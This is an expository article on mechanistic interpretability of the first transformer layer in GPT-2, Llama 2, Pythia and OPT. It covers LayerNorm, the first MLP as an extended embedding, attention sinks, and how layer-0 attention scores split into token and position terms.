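# What the first layers of a transformer language model compute

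## The first layer and two accounts of what it does

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. It turns each piece of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, and Llama 2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32. The layers in a model share one design and differ only in their weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the mechanisms inside such networks and try to work out what the weights compute. The first layer is a convenient place to start because its input is simple enough to list in full. It also matters because every later layer works on its output.

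Researchers disagree about how much happens in the early layers. On the cleanup account, these layers mainly prepare their input by bringing the vectors to a common scale, adding stored information about each token and recombining words that were split into several tokens. On the structured account, they already run distinct computations over several tokens, such as checking whether a word has occurred before or summarising the surrounding text, and later layers depend on the results.

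### One word on its way through layer 0

Before the model runs, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Common words have their own entry, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, "sapiens" in "Homo sapiens" becomes "_sap" and "iens", where the underscore stands for a space. The splits follow letter statistics and have little to do with meaning. The same piece "iens" also follows "Al" in "Aliens".

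For every vocabulary entry the model stores one learned vector, the embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The embedding of "iens" is the same wherever "iens" occurs. The model also needs to know the order of the tokens, and models differ in how they supply it. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions: it keeps a second table with one vector per position and adds the two, so that the vector entering layer 0 at position $i$ is

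$$x_i = e_i + p_i$$

with $e_i$ the token's embedding and $p_i$ the position's vector. Llama 2 uses rotary encoding (RoPE), which adds nothing to the vector. Instead, each attention head rotates the vectors it compares by angles that grow with position, so that how well two tokens match depends on the distance between them. In GPT-2, then, any component can read the position off the vector itself. In a rotary model position acts only inside attention.

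From here on, the vector at each position is a running total. Every attention block and every MLP block reads this total and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the total the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what each layer adds unless a later layer cancels it.

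Before attention, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of each vector $x_i$ in the stream, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The division removes the effect of the vector's overall size while preserving the proportions within it.

Attention comes next, and it is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has twelve attention heads per layer, each of which does two jobs. One is scoring. The head computes a query vector from the current position and a key vector from every position up to and including the current one, and takes the dot product of the query with each key. A softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The other job is copying. The head computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the weights, and maps the average back into the residual stream:

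$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v(x_j)\, W^O, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in GPT-2 small, and $W^O$ is the head's output matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two jobs are separable, with the scores determining which positions a head reads and the value path determining what it copies from them.

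Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from GPT-2's weights alone which earlier token each first-layer head would match most strongly with a given current token. For "iens", heads 4 and 7 both rank "_sap" first out of the whole vocabulary. This ranking leaves out position and covers only the attention scores, so it gives good reason to expect these heads to read from "_sap" but does not show what they copy.

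Because $j \le i$ in the formula, "iens" can receive information from "_sap", but not the reverse. A vector for the whole word can therefore form only at its last piece, which is where *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found such vectors in Llama 2 and other models.

The MLP is the last part of the layer. It processes each position separately, applying another LayerNorm and then multiplying the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of numbers called neurons (typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions). It passes each neuron through a nonlinear function, then uses a second matrix to return the result to the stream's size. In GPT-2, the attention heads have already added their output by this point, so the MLP at "iens" responds to both "iens" and any information the heads moved there from "_sap". In Pythia, a family of open models, attention and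 the MLP instead run in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the current token, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

At the end of layer 0 in GPT-2 small, the vector at "iens" is the sum of a token embedding, a position vector, twelve head outputs and one MLP output. Any information it holds about "_sap", "Homo" or the previous paragraph must have come through those twelve heads.

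### Layer numbering

The first transformer block is layer 0 here and the second is layer 1. Many papers and most code count this way. "Head 0.1" in *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2*, for example, means head 1 of layer 0. Other papers count from one, as Lad and colleagues do when they write a swap of neighbouring layers as 1-2-4-3-5.

Confusing the two ways of numbering layers can reverse a finding. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, conclude that Llama 2-7B starts joining word pieces at "Layer 1", which is the second block because they count from zero. They ran the model on pairs of split words with the same last piece and copied internal vectors at that piece from one run into the other. Copying vectors from before the second block made no difference, because no information from the earlier piece had yet reached the last one. A reader who took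 "Layer 1" to mean the first block would wrongly conclude that the joining starts there. Kaplan and colleagues report that the last piece of a split word pays extra attention to its earlier pieces in "layers 1–2". This agrees with Busigin and Pinter if the layers are counted from zero, but if they are counted from one, the first block is also among the layers that do the joining.

Phrases like "the residual stream at layer 1" can also be ambiguous, since they can mean the stream as it enters the layer or as it leaves. Busigin and Pinter use separate names for the two. At layer 0 the difference between them is what the first layer computes, because the stream contains only embeddings until the layer adds its output.

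### Where the two accounts come from

Lad and colleagues deleted or swapped single layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that the models still performed well without most of the middle layers, but very badly without the first. They inferred that the first layer is less a normal layer than "an extension of the embedding", which enriches each token before later layers process it. In their scheme, the next step is detokenization, which combines the pieces of a word or name into one representation. But deleting a layer removes everything it does, so performance would also drop sharply if the first layer did many multi-token computations. The inference is therefore stronger for Pythia, whose first MLP can't use context by design, than for GPT-2.

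The structured account draws mostly on close studies of GPT-2 small. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sorts the twelve heads of layer 0 by where they attend. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the previous five tokens. Six heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) spread their attention over roughly the last 50 tokens, with less weight on more distant ones. Heads 1 and 5 attend almost entirely to earlier copies of the current token. The role of head 11 is unclear. If this sorting is right, most of the layer's attention serves purposes unrelated to the current token by itself. The post traces the output of the six broad heads into MLP neurons of the same layer, including one that fires on religious texts, but leaves open how much later layers rely on those neurons. It covers only one small model.

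### Three parts of a layer's output

The two accounts are easier to compare if we split the layer's output by source. Let $f$ be the vector that layer 0's heads and MLP together add to the residual stream at some position. Using averages over a large body of ordinary text, we can divide $f$ into three parts that sum exactly to $f$.

- The context-free part is the average of $f$ over all texts that have the same token at the same position.
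- The local part is the change in that average once the texts must also share the few tokens just before. Five is a natural choice, given the reach of heads 3, 4 and 7.
- The wide-context part is whatever remains, and reflects text further back.

The context-free part at "iens" is the same after "_sap" as after "Al". The difference between "sapiens" and "Aliens" is in the local part. If the layer also uses words several sentences back to register that the passage is about fossils rather than film, that information is in the wide-context part. Each part's share of the variance of $f$ measures its size.

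These parts do not correspond to the components of the layer. Attention contributes to the context-free part because heads put some weight on the current token itself, and in GPT-2 the MLP can contribute to all three parts. If most occurrences of "iens" in the sample follow "_sap", the average for "iens" already leans towards "sapiens", so some of what looks context-free comes from the predictability of English.

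With the split in hand, the accounts become claims that an experiment could show to be false:

- Narrow cleanup: the context-free part is nearly everything. Replace layer 0's output at every position with its context-free part, and the model's predictions should barely change. If they get much worse, the claim is wrong.
- Broad cleanup: the context-free part plus the repair of split words is nearly everything. The claim fails if a model that keeps both still predicts much worse than the intact one.
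- Structured: layer 0 computes particular results from several tokens, and later layers use them. Someone has to name the result in advance, for example "this token has occurred before", and show that editing it alone changes later layers in the expected way. If the results are missing from the output, or present and unused, the claim fails.

A part that accounts for little of the variance may still carry a signal that determines later computation. Busigin and Pinter describe something like this in layer 1 of Llama 2, where attention writes only a weak trace of a word's earlier piece, but the MLP needs that trace to assemble the right word. Measuring variance could therefore support the narrow cleanup account while intervening on the same layer supported the structured account.

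### How much of the dispute is about a word

Two researchers could agree that heads 4 and 7 carry information from "_sap" to "iens" and that the MLP turns the combination into a vector for "sapiens", but disagree about how to describe this, and no measurement would settle the disagreement. One could call it cleanup, because it undoes an arbitrary cut and gives later layers what a better tokenizer would have given them from the start. The other could call it structured computation, because the result depends on the two tokens jointly and would be different if "iens" followed "Al".

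The word "repair" also gets harder to apply as the examples move away from "sapiens". Kamoda and colleagues found that head 7 matches "_Jackson" most strongly with "_Peter", then "_Jesse", then "_Michael". The tokenizer hasn't split any of these names, and the match helps distinguish three people called Jackson. If joining "_Peter" and "_Jackson" counts as cleanup, then cleanup includes recognising names, which brings the broad claim much closer to the structured one.

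A second awkward case comes from the context-free part. Many attention heads in later layers place most of their weight on the first position of the text, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces this partly to the way the first layer's MLP transforms the position vector. No other token is involved, so the finding is compatible with narrow cleanup, but "tidying" poorly describes a signal that later heads depend on.

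Apart from the terminology, it is still an open question how large the local and wide-context parts of layer 0 are, and whether later layers use them and for what. The answers probably vary between models. For the joining of split words, Llama 2-7B's layer 0 looks like narrow cleanup, because Busigin and Pinter found no sign that it carries information from the earlier piece to the last one. Setting its MLP's output to zero did harm the joining, about as much as doing the same in layer 1, but that could happen even if the MLP only prepared each token separately. GPT-2's layer 0 has weights that suit the joining of pieces, which suggests that it may help join them, though this is weaker evidence than an intervention.

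### The main methods

Activation patching copies an internal vector from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" in one run and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" in another. A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one vector copied from the Eiffel run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that vector carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

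Ablation replaces a component's output and measures how much worse the model performs. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) cautions that zero is an arbitrary value and that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. The choice of method matters a great deal in layer 0, because zero ablation removes all three parts of the output, while resampling from another text with the same token at the same position keeps the context-free part.

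A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vectors. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it, so the information may be there even if a probe fails. A successful probe also does not prove that the model uses the information the probe found.

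A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder computes $f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as $W_{\text{dec}}f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding with few active entries, and researchers then try to interpret those entries as features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, rebuilding alone cannot reliably separate them. This matters for early layers because, where "iens" nearly always follows "_sap", the dictionary may hold a single entry for both the token and the word.

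## What the first layer does to a token without looking at other tokens

The narrow cleanup account predicts that layer 0's output depends almost entirely on the current token and its position. Support for it should come from LayerNorm and the first MLP, because both process each position separately. Much of what researchers have found there fits the account, but one finding fits less well. The way GPT-2's first MLP transforms the first position's vector largely determines where heads many layers later put more than half of their attention.

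### LayerNorm and the size of embeddings

In GPT-2, rarer tokens tend to have larger embeddings. Kamoda and colleagues computed the variance of the 768 numbers in each token's embedding and found a rank correlation of −0.63 with how often the token occurs in OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. Without a correction, an attention head would tend to produce more extreme scores for rare tokens simply because their vectors are longer.

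LayerNorm removes this difference. A vector of $d$ numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has length $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so dividing by $\sigma$ gives every vector the same length, about 27.7 when $d$ is 768. Kamoda and colleagues found that the variance of embedding lengths across the vocabulary falls from 0.19 to 0.00. LayerNorm would bring this variance close to zero for any set of embeddings, but the uneven lengths beforehand and their link to frequency are particular to GPT-2.

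The model never normalises a token embedding by itself, however. It normalises the sum of the token embedding $e$ and the position vector $p$, whose variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(e+p) = \mathrm{Var}(e) + \mathrm{Var}(p) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(e,p)$$

Kamoda and colleagues found that the covariance is typically 46 times smaller than the average variance of a token embedding, and that $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is nearly constant across positions. The equalising therefore carries over to the sum, but it equalises only the total. A larger token embedding makes up more of the normalised vector, and position makes up less, so a rare word should reach the first attention heads with a weaker position signal than "the" does.

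A token's vector still carries information about the token's frequency after LayerNorm. Part of each attention score in layer 0 depends only on the earlier token's embedding. After normalisation, this part has a rank correlation with token frequency of −0.68 in head 7 and −0.31 in head 1. In head 7, it therefore tends to be higher for rare tokens, whatever the current token is. This difference must come from the direction of the tokens' vectors, since their lengths no longer differ.

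LayerNorm does tidy its input, but this supports the cleanup account less than it might seem to. It rescales only the copy that attention or the MLP reads, so the vectors in the residual stream keep their uneven lengths. It also precedes every attention block and MLP in the model, so it can't explain what is special about layer 0. Under the cleanup account, that explanation has to come from the first MLP.

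### The extended embedding

Suppose the first MLP reads a token's embedding and nothing else. The embedding plus the MLP's output is then

$$\tilde{e}_t = e_t + \mathrm{MLP}_0(\mathrm{LN}(e_t))$$

where $t$ is the token. This is the extended embedding. It has one fixed value for each vocabulary entry, so all 50,257 of them would fit in a table of the same shape as GPT-2's original embeddings. Some model designs precompute such a table.

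Whether the formula describes a real model depends on how the layer connects attention to the MLP. In a sequential block, which GPT-2 uses, attention runs first and the MLP reads the result:

$$y = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x' = y + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(y))$$

In a parallel block, which Pythia uses, both read the same input:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

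(The two LayerNorms in each formula have separate learned weights.) Pythia uses rotary position embeddings, so $x$ in layer 0 is the token embedding alone. Its first MLP therefore computes exactly the second term of the extended embedding. This holds only for the first MLP, because by layer 1 the stream also contains whatever the heads of layer 0 copied from other positions.

In GPT-2, the MLP's input is $e + p$ plus the output of twelve heads, so the extended embedding is an approximation. Its quality depends on how strongly the MLP responds to what the heads add. The formula would be almost exact for a neuron that fires on "iens" after any word, but not for one that fires on "iens" only after "_sap". The first token of a text is the only exception, because it can attend only to itself, so everything layer 0 adds there, including the attention output, is context-free.

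### The argument from shared matrices

The idea that GPT-2's first MLP is "basically part of the embed" comes from a comment under *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, an Alignment Forum post about a study of GPT-2 small. The commenter was almost certainly Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, whose name is on a later answer in the same exchange in *All of Aryaman Arora's Comments + Replies*. When Arora asked what he meant, he said with "medium confidence" that the first attention block isn't used for much and that the first MLP holds most of the information about which token is at each position. His evidence was that ablating this MLP ruins the model while ablating other MLPs doesn't, and that tasks which should depend on token identity depend heavily on this MLP. He hadn't checked whether the same was true of larger GPT-2 models.

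A demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting language models, makes the same proposal and adds a possible reason. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to turn the last vector into scores for the next token. The notebook calls this "pretty unprincipled", because the two operations are not inverses, and suggests that the model uses some of its parameters to overcome the problem.

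If we removed all of GPT-2's layers and ignored position and LayerNorm, the score for token $b$ following token $a$ would be the dot product of their embeddings, $e_a \cdot e_b$. This equals $e_b \cdot e_a$, so the model would give "York" after "New" the same score as "New" after "York". It would also tend to predict that each token repeats, because a vector usually has a larger dot product with itself than with others of similar length. Arora observed this second effect in GPT-2. When he multiplied the embeddings by the output matrix, the top-scoring token was nearly always the input token. But in GPT-Neo 125M, a model of about the same size, all the embeddings share a large common offset, and the same multiplication always gave the top score to the token with the longest vector.

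An early MLP could fix both problems by rewriting each token in new directions that later layers can read but that the output matrix doesn't turn into a prediction of the same token. This would explain why training doesn't put the extended embedding into the embedding table, which is also used at the output.

Shared matrices probably aren't the whole explanation, though. Pythia has separate matrices for input and output, and Lad and colleagues found that it also performs very badly without its first layer. If shared matrices were the only reason, Pythia should depend on layer 0 much less than GPT-2 does. However, deleting the layer also removed its attention heads, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the MLP.

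The ablation evidence has a similar weakness, because zeroing an MLP doesn't show whether it acts as an extended embedding or computes a more complicated function. Nabeshima reported in a forum comment that zeroing the first MLP of a small four-layer model, apparently trained on simple children's stories, raised its loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) from 1.13 to 3.72. Zeroing one of the other three MLPs raised it to between 1.56 and 2.07, so the first MLP clearly mattered most.

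The notebook's own, more specific experiment used pairs of prompts that differed in one name, such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to" and the same prompt with the second "John" changed to "Mary". Each MLP's output was copied from one run into the other. This had little effect on which name the model predicted, except when the output came from the first MLP at the changed name. That result would be expected if later layers read the token's identity from the first MLP, but the author calls the evidence only suggestive.

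### Two tests in GPT-2 small

In *Copy Suppression* (2023), McDougall, Conmy and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They ran GPT-2 small on 3,000 documents and subtracted the original token embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP added its output. The loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044, whereas it should have risen if later layers needed the original embedding. They credit Ryan Greenblatt with first noticing this result.

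By the end of layer 0, then, GPT-2 small no longer needs the original embedding $e_t$. McDougall and colleagues therefore define their "effective embedding" as the first MLP's output alone, computed with attention switched off and without adding $e_t$ back. In the subtraction experiment, however, layer 0's twelve attention heads ran normally, and their output stayed in the stream and fed into the first MLP. So the experiment shows that later layers get token identity from layer 0's output and not from the original embedding, but it doesn't show how much else they get from that output.

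McDougall and colleagues partly answered this by studying a late head, head 7 of layer 10, which suppresses copying. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again, and this head attends back to "love" in the prompt and lowers the score for repeating it. The team asked whether they could predict the head's behaviour from effective embeddings alone.

Passing a vocabulary entry's effective embedding through the head's value path shows which next-token scores the head would lower. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. In ordinary text, the same was true in 78.24% of the cases examined, all of which were ones where the head gave more than 10% of its attention to some token. The vector the head reads in ordinary text has been through ten layers and could have picked up a great deal from context. The two figures are close, which suggests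 that context adds little to what the head uses to suppress a token.

The head's attention scores were harder to predict. McDougall and colleagues took text where the head was especially useful, picked the two tokens it attended to most, and cut the key input at those tokens down to the part that lies along the effective embedding. Attention to these tokens averaged 0.21 before the change, and the median drop was 0.09. They then tried a richer approximation, running the model with all attention blocked except to the current token and the first token of the text, and using the vector that arrived at layer 10. The median drop was now 0.06. Some of what the effective embedding lacked, then, was further processing of the same token in later layers. Most of the gap remained, and at least part of it probably comes from other tokens. (Because they had picked tokens with unusually high attention,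 almost any approximation would have lowered it somewhat.)

The two results are consistent if context mainly determines where this head attends and token identity determines what it suppresses. They are good evidence that later layers read the extended embedding, but weaker evidence that nothing else in the early layers matters. The evidence also comes from one head in one small model.

### Neurons that detect a single token

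If the first MLP extends the embedding, some of its neurons should respond to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) found many such neurons. It compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting weights and looked for neurons that activate on the same inputs in all five. The most common kind activates on a single word or word piece, and these neurons are mostly in the first two layers.

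Some of these neurons make distinctions that the tokenizer obscures. The word "on" has four entries in the vocabulary, depending on capitalisation and on whether a space comes first. Several neurons may respond to the same word but differ in how they respond to these variants, or to whether the token stands alone, begins a word or falls inside one. Other neurons respond to a letter of the alphabet and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters had at least one such neuron. The model receives a token such as "iens" as a single entry, without its spelling, so a neuron that marks first letters adds useful information. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model uses such neurons to build an "extended" embedding with more capacity than the original.

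Their method selects for this sort of result, though. Only 1–5% of neurons recur across the five models, and simple detectors are probably the easiest to match. We can infer little from the count about the other 95% or more.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked for token detectors in OPT, a family of models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. A neuron in most of these models is either exactly zero or active, so they could record when each one switches on. They counted a neuron as a token detector if it was active at least 95% of the time when a token from some small group appeared, and that group accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

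These neurons are nearly context-free even though attention runs before the MLP in OPT. But Voita and colleagues recorded only whether a neuron was active, so how strongly it activated could still vary with the surrounding text.

Voita and colleagues also compared what each neuron adds to the stream with the vectors for the vocabulary entries. One detector for "weather" promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. This fits well with the shared-matrix argument that the raw embedding favours repeating the current token. The neuron cancels that tendency and adds plausible next words. This may also help explain why GPT-2 did slightly better without its original embedding. If the first MLP cancels only part of the embedding, subtracting the remainder would complete the cancellation. None of these studies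 tested that directly.

A neuron that responds to "weather" by predicting "conditions" does more than clean up its input, because it makes an initial guess at the next token. It uses no other token, so the narrow cleanup account can cover it, but only if "enriching" a token includes predicting what follows it.

In the largest OPT model, each layer has detectors for at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers together cover more than 10,000, because each one mostly detects tokens that the layers below it don't. Many layers therefore extend the embedding, not only layer 0. OPT models with 13 billion parameters or more have many detectors from the first layer, while in most of the smaller ones the number rises over the early layers and then falls. Findings about layer 0 in GPT-2 small may therefore not carry over to larger models.

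### The first position and the attention sink

The first MLP also processes position. Voita and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that activate at certain positions regardless of the text. In the smallest OPT model, ten neurons in the second layer divide the full range of positions between them. In GPT-2, such neurons are concentrated in layers 0 to 2. Gurnee and colleagues found these neurons slightly puzzling, since the model could have learned the same information directly in its position vectors.

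At the first position, this processing helps to create the attention sink, the heavy attention that many later heads pay to that position. To show how this happens in GPT-2 small, Ran-Milo and colleagues define the effective positional encoding of position $i$ as

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i)$$

$\mathrm{EPE}_i$ is the extended embedding's counterpart for position. It leaves out the token, LayerNorm and attention, so it may differ from what position contributes on real inputs. One test ran the first MLP on real inputs with and without the position vector and compared the change in output with $\mathrm{EPE}_i$. The median cosine similarity (1 means an identical direction) was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first. When the test included LayerNorm and attention at the first position, the median fell to 0.76. The formula therefore approximates the MLP's part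 well and the whole layer more roughly.

The sink begins when the MLP turns the first position vector into a signal in which three of the 768 entries are each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. Researchers call such values massive activations. The signal stays in the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

Next, each later head multiplies the stream at every position by its key matrix $W_K$ to produce keys. GPT-2's heads also add a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. The bias contributes the following amount to the score for attending to position $j$:

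$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

The current token doesn't appear in this expression, so $\Delta_j$ raises or lowers the score for position $j$ by the same amount for every token that might attend to it.

The bias and key matrices are most sensitive to the same three entries that are enormous at the first position. This makes $\Delta_1$ much larger than the value at any other position, and heads in most later layers attend to the first position by default.

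Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this with 300 passages of English, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured how much tokens in the second half of a passage attended to the first position, averaged over all heads in layers 3 to 10. They then changed one part of the model at a time.

| Change | Attention to first position | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | .563 | 100% |
| First position vector replaced by the second | .017 | 3.0% |
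| Processed signals of the first two positions swapped | .035 | 6.2% |
| Raw signals of the first two positions swapped | .557 | 99.0% |
| All position vectors removed | .099 | 17.5% |
| First token's embedding set to zero | .561 | 99.7% |
| Query biases set to zero | .251 | 44.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | .283 | 50.3% |
| Key weights for the three largest entries set to zero | .367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random entries set to zero | .563 | 100% |

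If there were no sink and tokens 21 to 40 spread their attention evenly over all the positions available to them, the first position would receive about .034. Swapping the processed signals lowers the actual figure to .035, which removes essentially all of the first position's advantage. Setting the first token's embedding to zero changes almost nothing, which rules out that heads attend to the first position because of the word there.

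In both swaps, Ran-Milo and colleagues edited the first MLP's output. They exchanged the part that lay along the processed signals in the first swap and the part that lay along the raw position vectors in the second. Attention was .557 after the second swap, so the raw direction within that output doesn't matter. The raw position vector still matters as an input to the MLP. Replacing it before the layer runs lowers attention to .017, because the MLP then has nothing unusual to transform.

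The evidence is also less specific to the first MLP than the swaps alone suggest. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all twelve MLPs, because they had noticed that later ones process position in a similar but weaker way. Half of the sink still survived. A good part of it also survived without the query biases. They conclude that secondary mechanisms, which they leave for future work, also contribute.

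### A second explanation based on LayerNorm

Kamoda and colleagues explain attention to the first position differently. They noticed that the first position's vector has far higher variance than the others. LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, so it shrinks the first position's contribution to an attention score more than those of other positions. The last position's vector has unusually low variance, probably because GPT-2 was never trained to predict a token after it.

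Dividing by a larger standard deviation can raise a token's attention weight if the scores are negative. Suppose a head's score before LayerNorm is −20 at every position, and the standard deviation is 4 at the first position and 1 elsewhere. After division, the first position has a score of −5 and the others still have −20, so softmax gives the first position almost all the weight. Kamoda and colleagues compare this to an if-then rule built into LayerNorm. They also found that the first position's advantage can disappear in longer texts, where the scores for nearby tokens rise above its score.

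The two explanations need not conflict, because they concern different layers. Kamoda and colleagues studied attention inside layer 0, before the first MLP runs. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured layers 3 to 10 and left out the first three, where sinks are weaker. Both explanations start from the same unusual position vector, and they may also be connected. If that vector is much larger than the token embedding added to it, the MLP receives nearly the same input after LayerNorm whatever the first token is, and can produce nearly the same signal every time. This would fit the finding that the first token's identity hardly matters, but neither group tested this connection.

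### How later heads use the sink

Attention weights must sum to one, so a head can't attend to nothing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it can come close by attending to the first position. In the version of GPT-2 medium they studied, the vector the median head would write from the first position is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 90% of its attention there therefore scales down what it copies from all other tokens to a tenth.

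Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seem to control this switch. One is in layer 4, and its activity normally helps turn off head 0 of layer 5. When they removed the neuron's positive activation from that head's input, the head attended less to the first position and wrote a longer vector into the stream.

These findings suggest that layer 0 of GPT-2 marks the first position without using any other token, and that later components use context to determine when a head attends to that position by default. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the marked position receives more than half of all attention across eight of the model's twelve layers. Because the mark doesn't depend on context, a model that kept only the context-free part of layer 0's output should keep this attention sink. The narrow cleanup account could therefore be right about where layer 0 gets its information but misleading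 about what the layer is for.

When researchers delete layer 0 from GPT-2, some of the increase in loss could come from later heads no longer being able to switch off, but they can't tell how much from the loss alone.

### Models without position vectors

The same mechanism can't exist unchanged in most recent models. Rotary models such as Llama 2 and Pythia have sinks even though they have no position vector for the first MLP to transform, and many models have sinks without query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite other groups' findings of sinks in models with rotary positions, in models with no position information, and in transformers without MLPs. They conclude that training can produce a sink using whichever components a model has. For example, a residual stream entry with the same value at every token could replace a missing query bias, because multiplying it by the query matrix adds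 the same vector to every query. They don't identify the mechanism that forms in rotary models.

The design of these models does limit where the signal could start. In Pythia, the first MLP gives the same output for a token wherever it occurs, so it can't single out the first position unless the text always opens with a special token. Without such a token, the difference has to start in attention. The first token attends only to itself, while the same token later in the text also attends to the tokens before it. Layer 0's heads therefore produce a different output at the first position, and a later MLP could amplify the difference. In a rotary model with sequential blocks, such as Llama 2, the first MLP could already amplify it, because its input includes the heads' output.

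## How first-layer attention decides where to look

Layer 0 can take in information from other tokens only through its attention heads, so how much structured computation it could do depends first on where those heads attend. In GPT-2 small, researchers can work this out largely from the weights, because the layer's input at each position is just a token embedding plus a position vector.

### Six terms in one score

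A head's score for attending from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key. GPT-2 adds a learned bias to each, so $q(x) = xW_Q + b_Q$ and $k(x) = xW_K + b_K$. Multiplying these out gives

$$q(x_i)\cdot k(x_j) = x_iW_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + b_QW_K^\top x_j^\top + q(x_i)\cdot b_K$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, and softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the term cancels. Kamoda and colleagues point out that GPT-2's key biases therefore have no effect on attention.

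We can shorten what remains by writing $M$ for $W_QW_K^\top$ and $b$ for $b_QW_K^\top$. LayerNorm's subtraction of the mean and its learned scale and shift are fixed linear steps, so $M$ and $b$ can absorb them. The only step left over is the division by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The head's input is then $(e_i + p_i)/\sigma_i$, and substituting this into the formula splits the score into six terms:

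$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_iMe_j^\top + p_iMp_j^\top + p_iMe_j^\top + e_iMp_j^\top}{\sigma_i\sigma_j} + \frac{b\,e_j^\top + b\,p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

| Term | Numerator | What it depends on | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token–token | $e_iMe_j^\top$ | Current token and earlier token | Large |
| Position–position | $p_iMp_j^\top$ | Current position and earlier position | Large |
| Position–token | $p_iMe_j^\top$ | Current position and earlier token | Smaller |
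| Token–position | $e_iMp_j^\top$ | Current token and earlier position | Smaller |
| Token alone | $b\,e_j^\top$ | Earlier token | Large |
| Position alone | $b\,p_j^\top$ | Earlier position | Large |

The last column comes from an experiment in which Kamoda and colleagues removed one term at a time and recomputed the attention weights. They compared the new weights with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of weights are identical and grows as they differ more. They plot the results for each head but give no summary numbers. Because softmax is nonlinear, removing two terms together could change the weights by more or less than the sum of their separate effects.

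Because the mixed terms are small, token and position influence attention almost independently. Which tokens a head favours depends little on the current token's position in the text, and how far back the head attends depends little on what the current token is.

The two terms that depend only on the earlier position or token come from the query bias. In later layers, the same kind of product between the query bias and the keys helps create the attention sink.

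### Why nearby tokens get more attention

In heads 1 and 7, which Kamoda and colleagues examine most closely, the position-alone term rises steadily along the text, apart from some unusual values at the start and end. A head can't attend to later positions, so the term favors the tokens closest to the current one and works like a fixed penalty for each token further back.

When attention scores fall linearly with distance, the attention weights decay exponentially. GPT-2 divides scores by 8 (the square root of 64) before softmax, so if the score falls by $m$ with each step back, each step multiplies the weight by $e^{-m/8}$. If $m$ is 0.16, the weight falls to 37% of its starting value over 50 tokens. If $m$ is 1.6, the same fall takes five tokens. A difference in slope alone would be enough to make one head attend to the last few words and another to the last few sentences.

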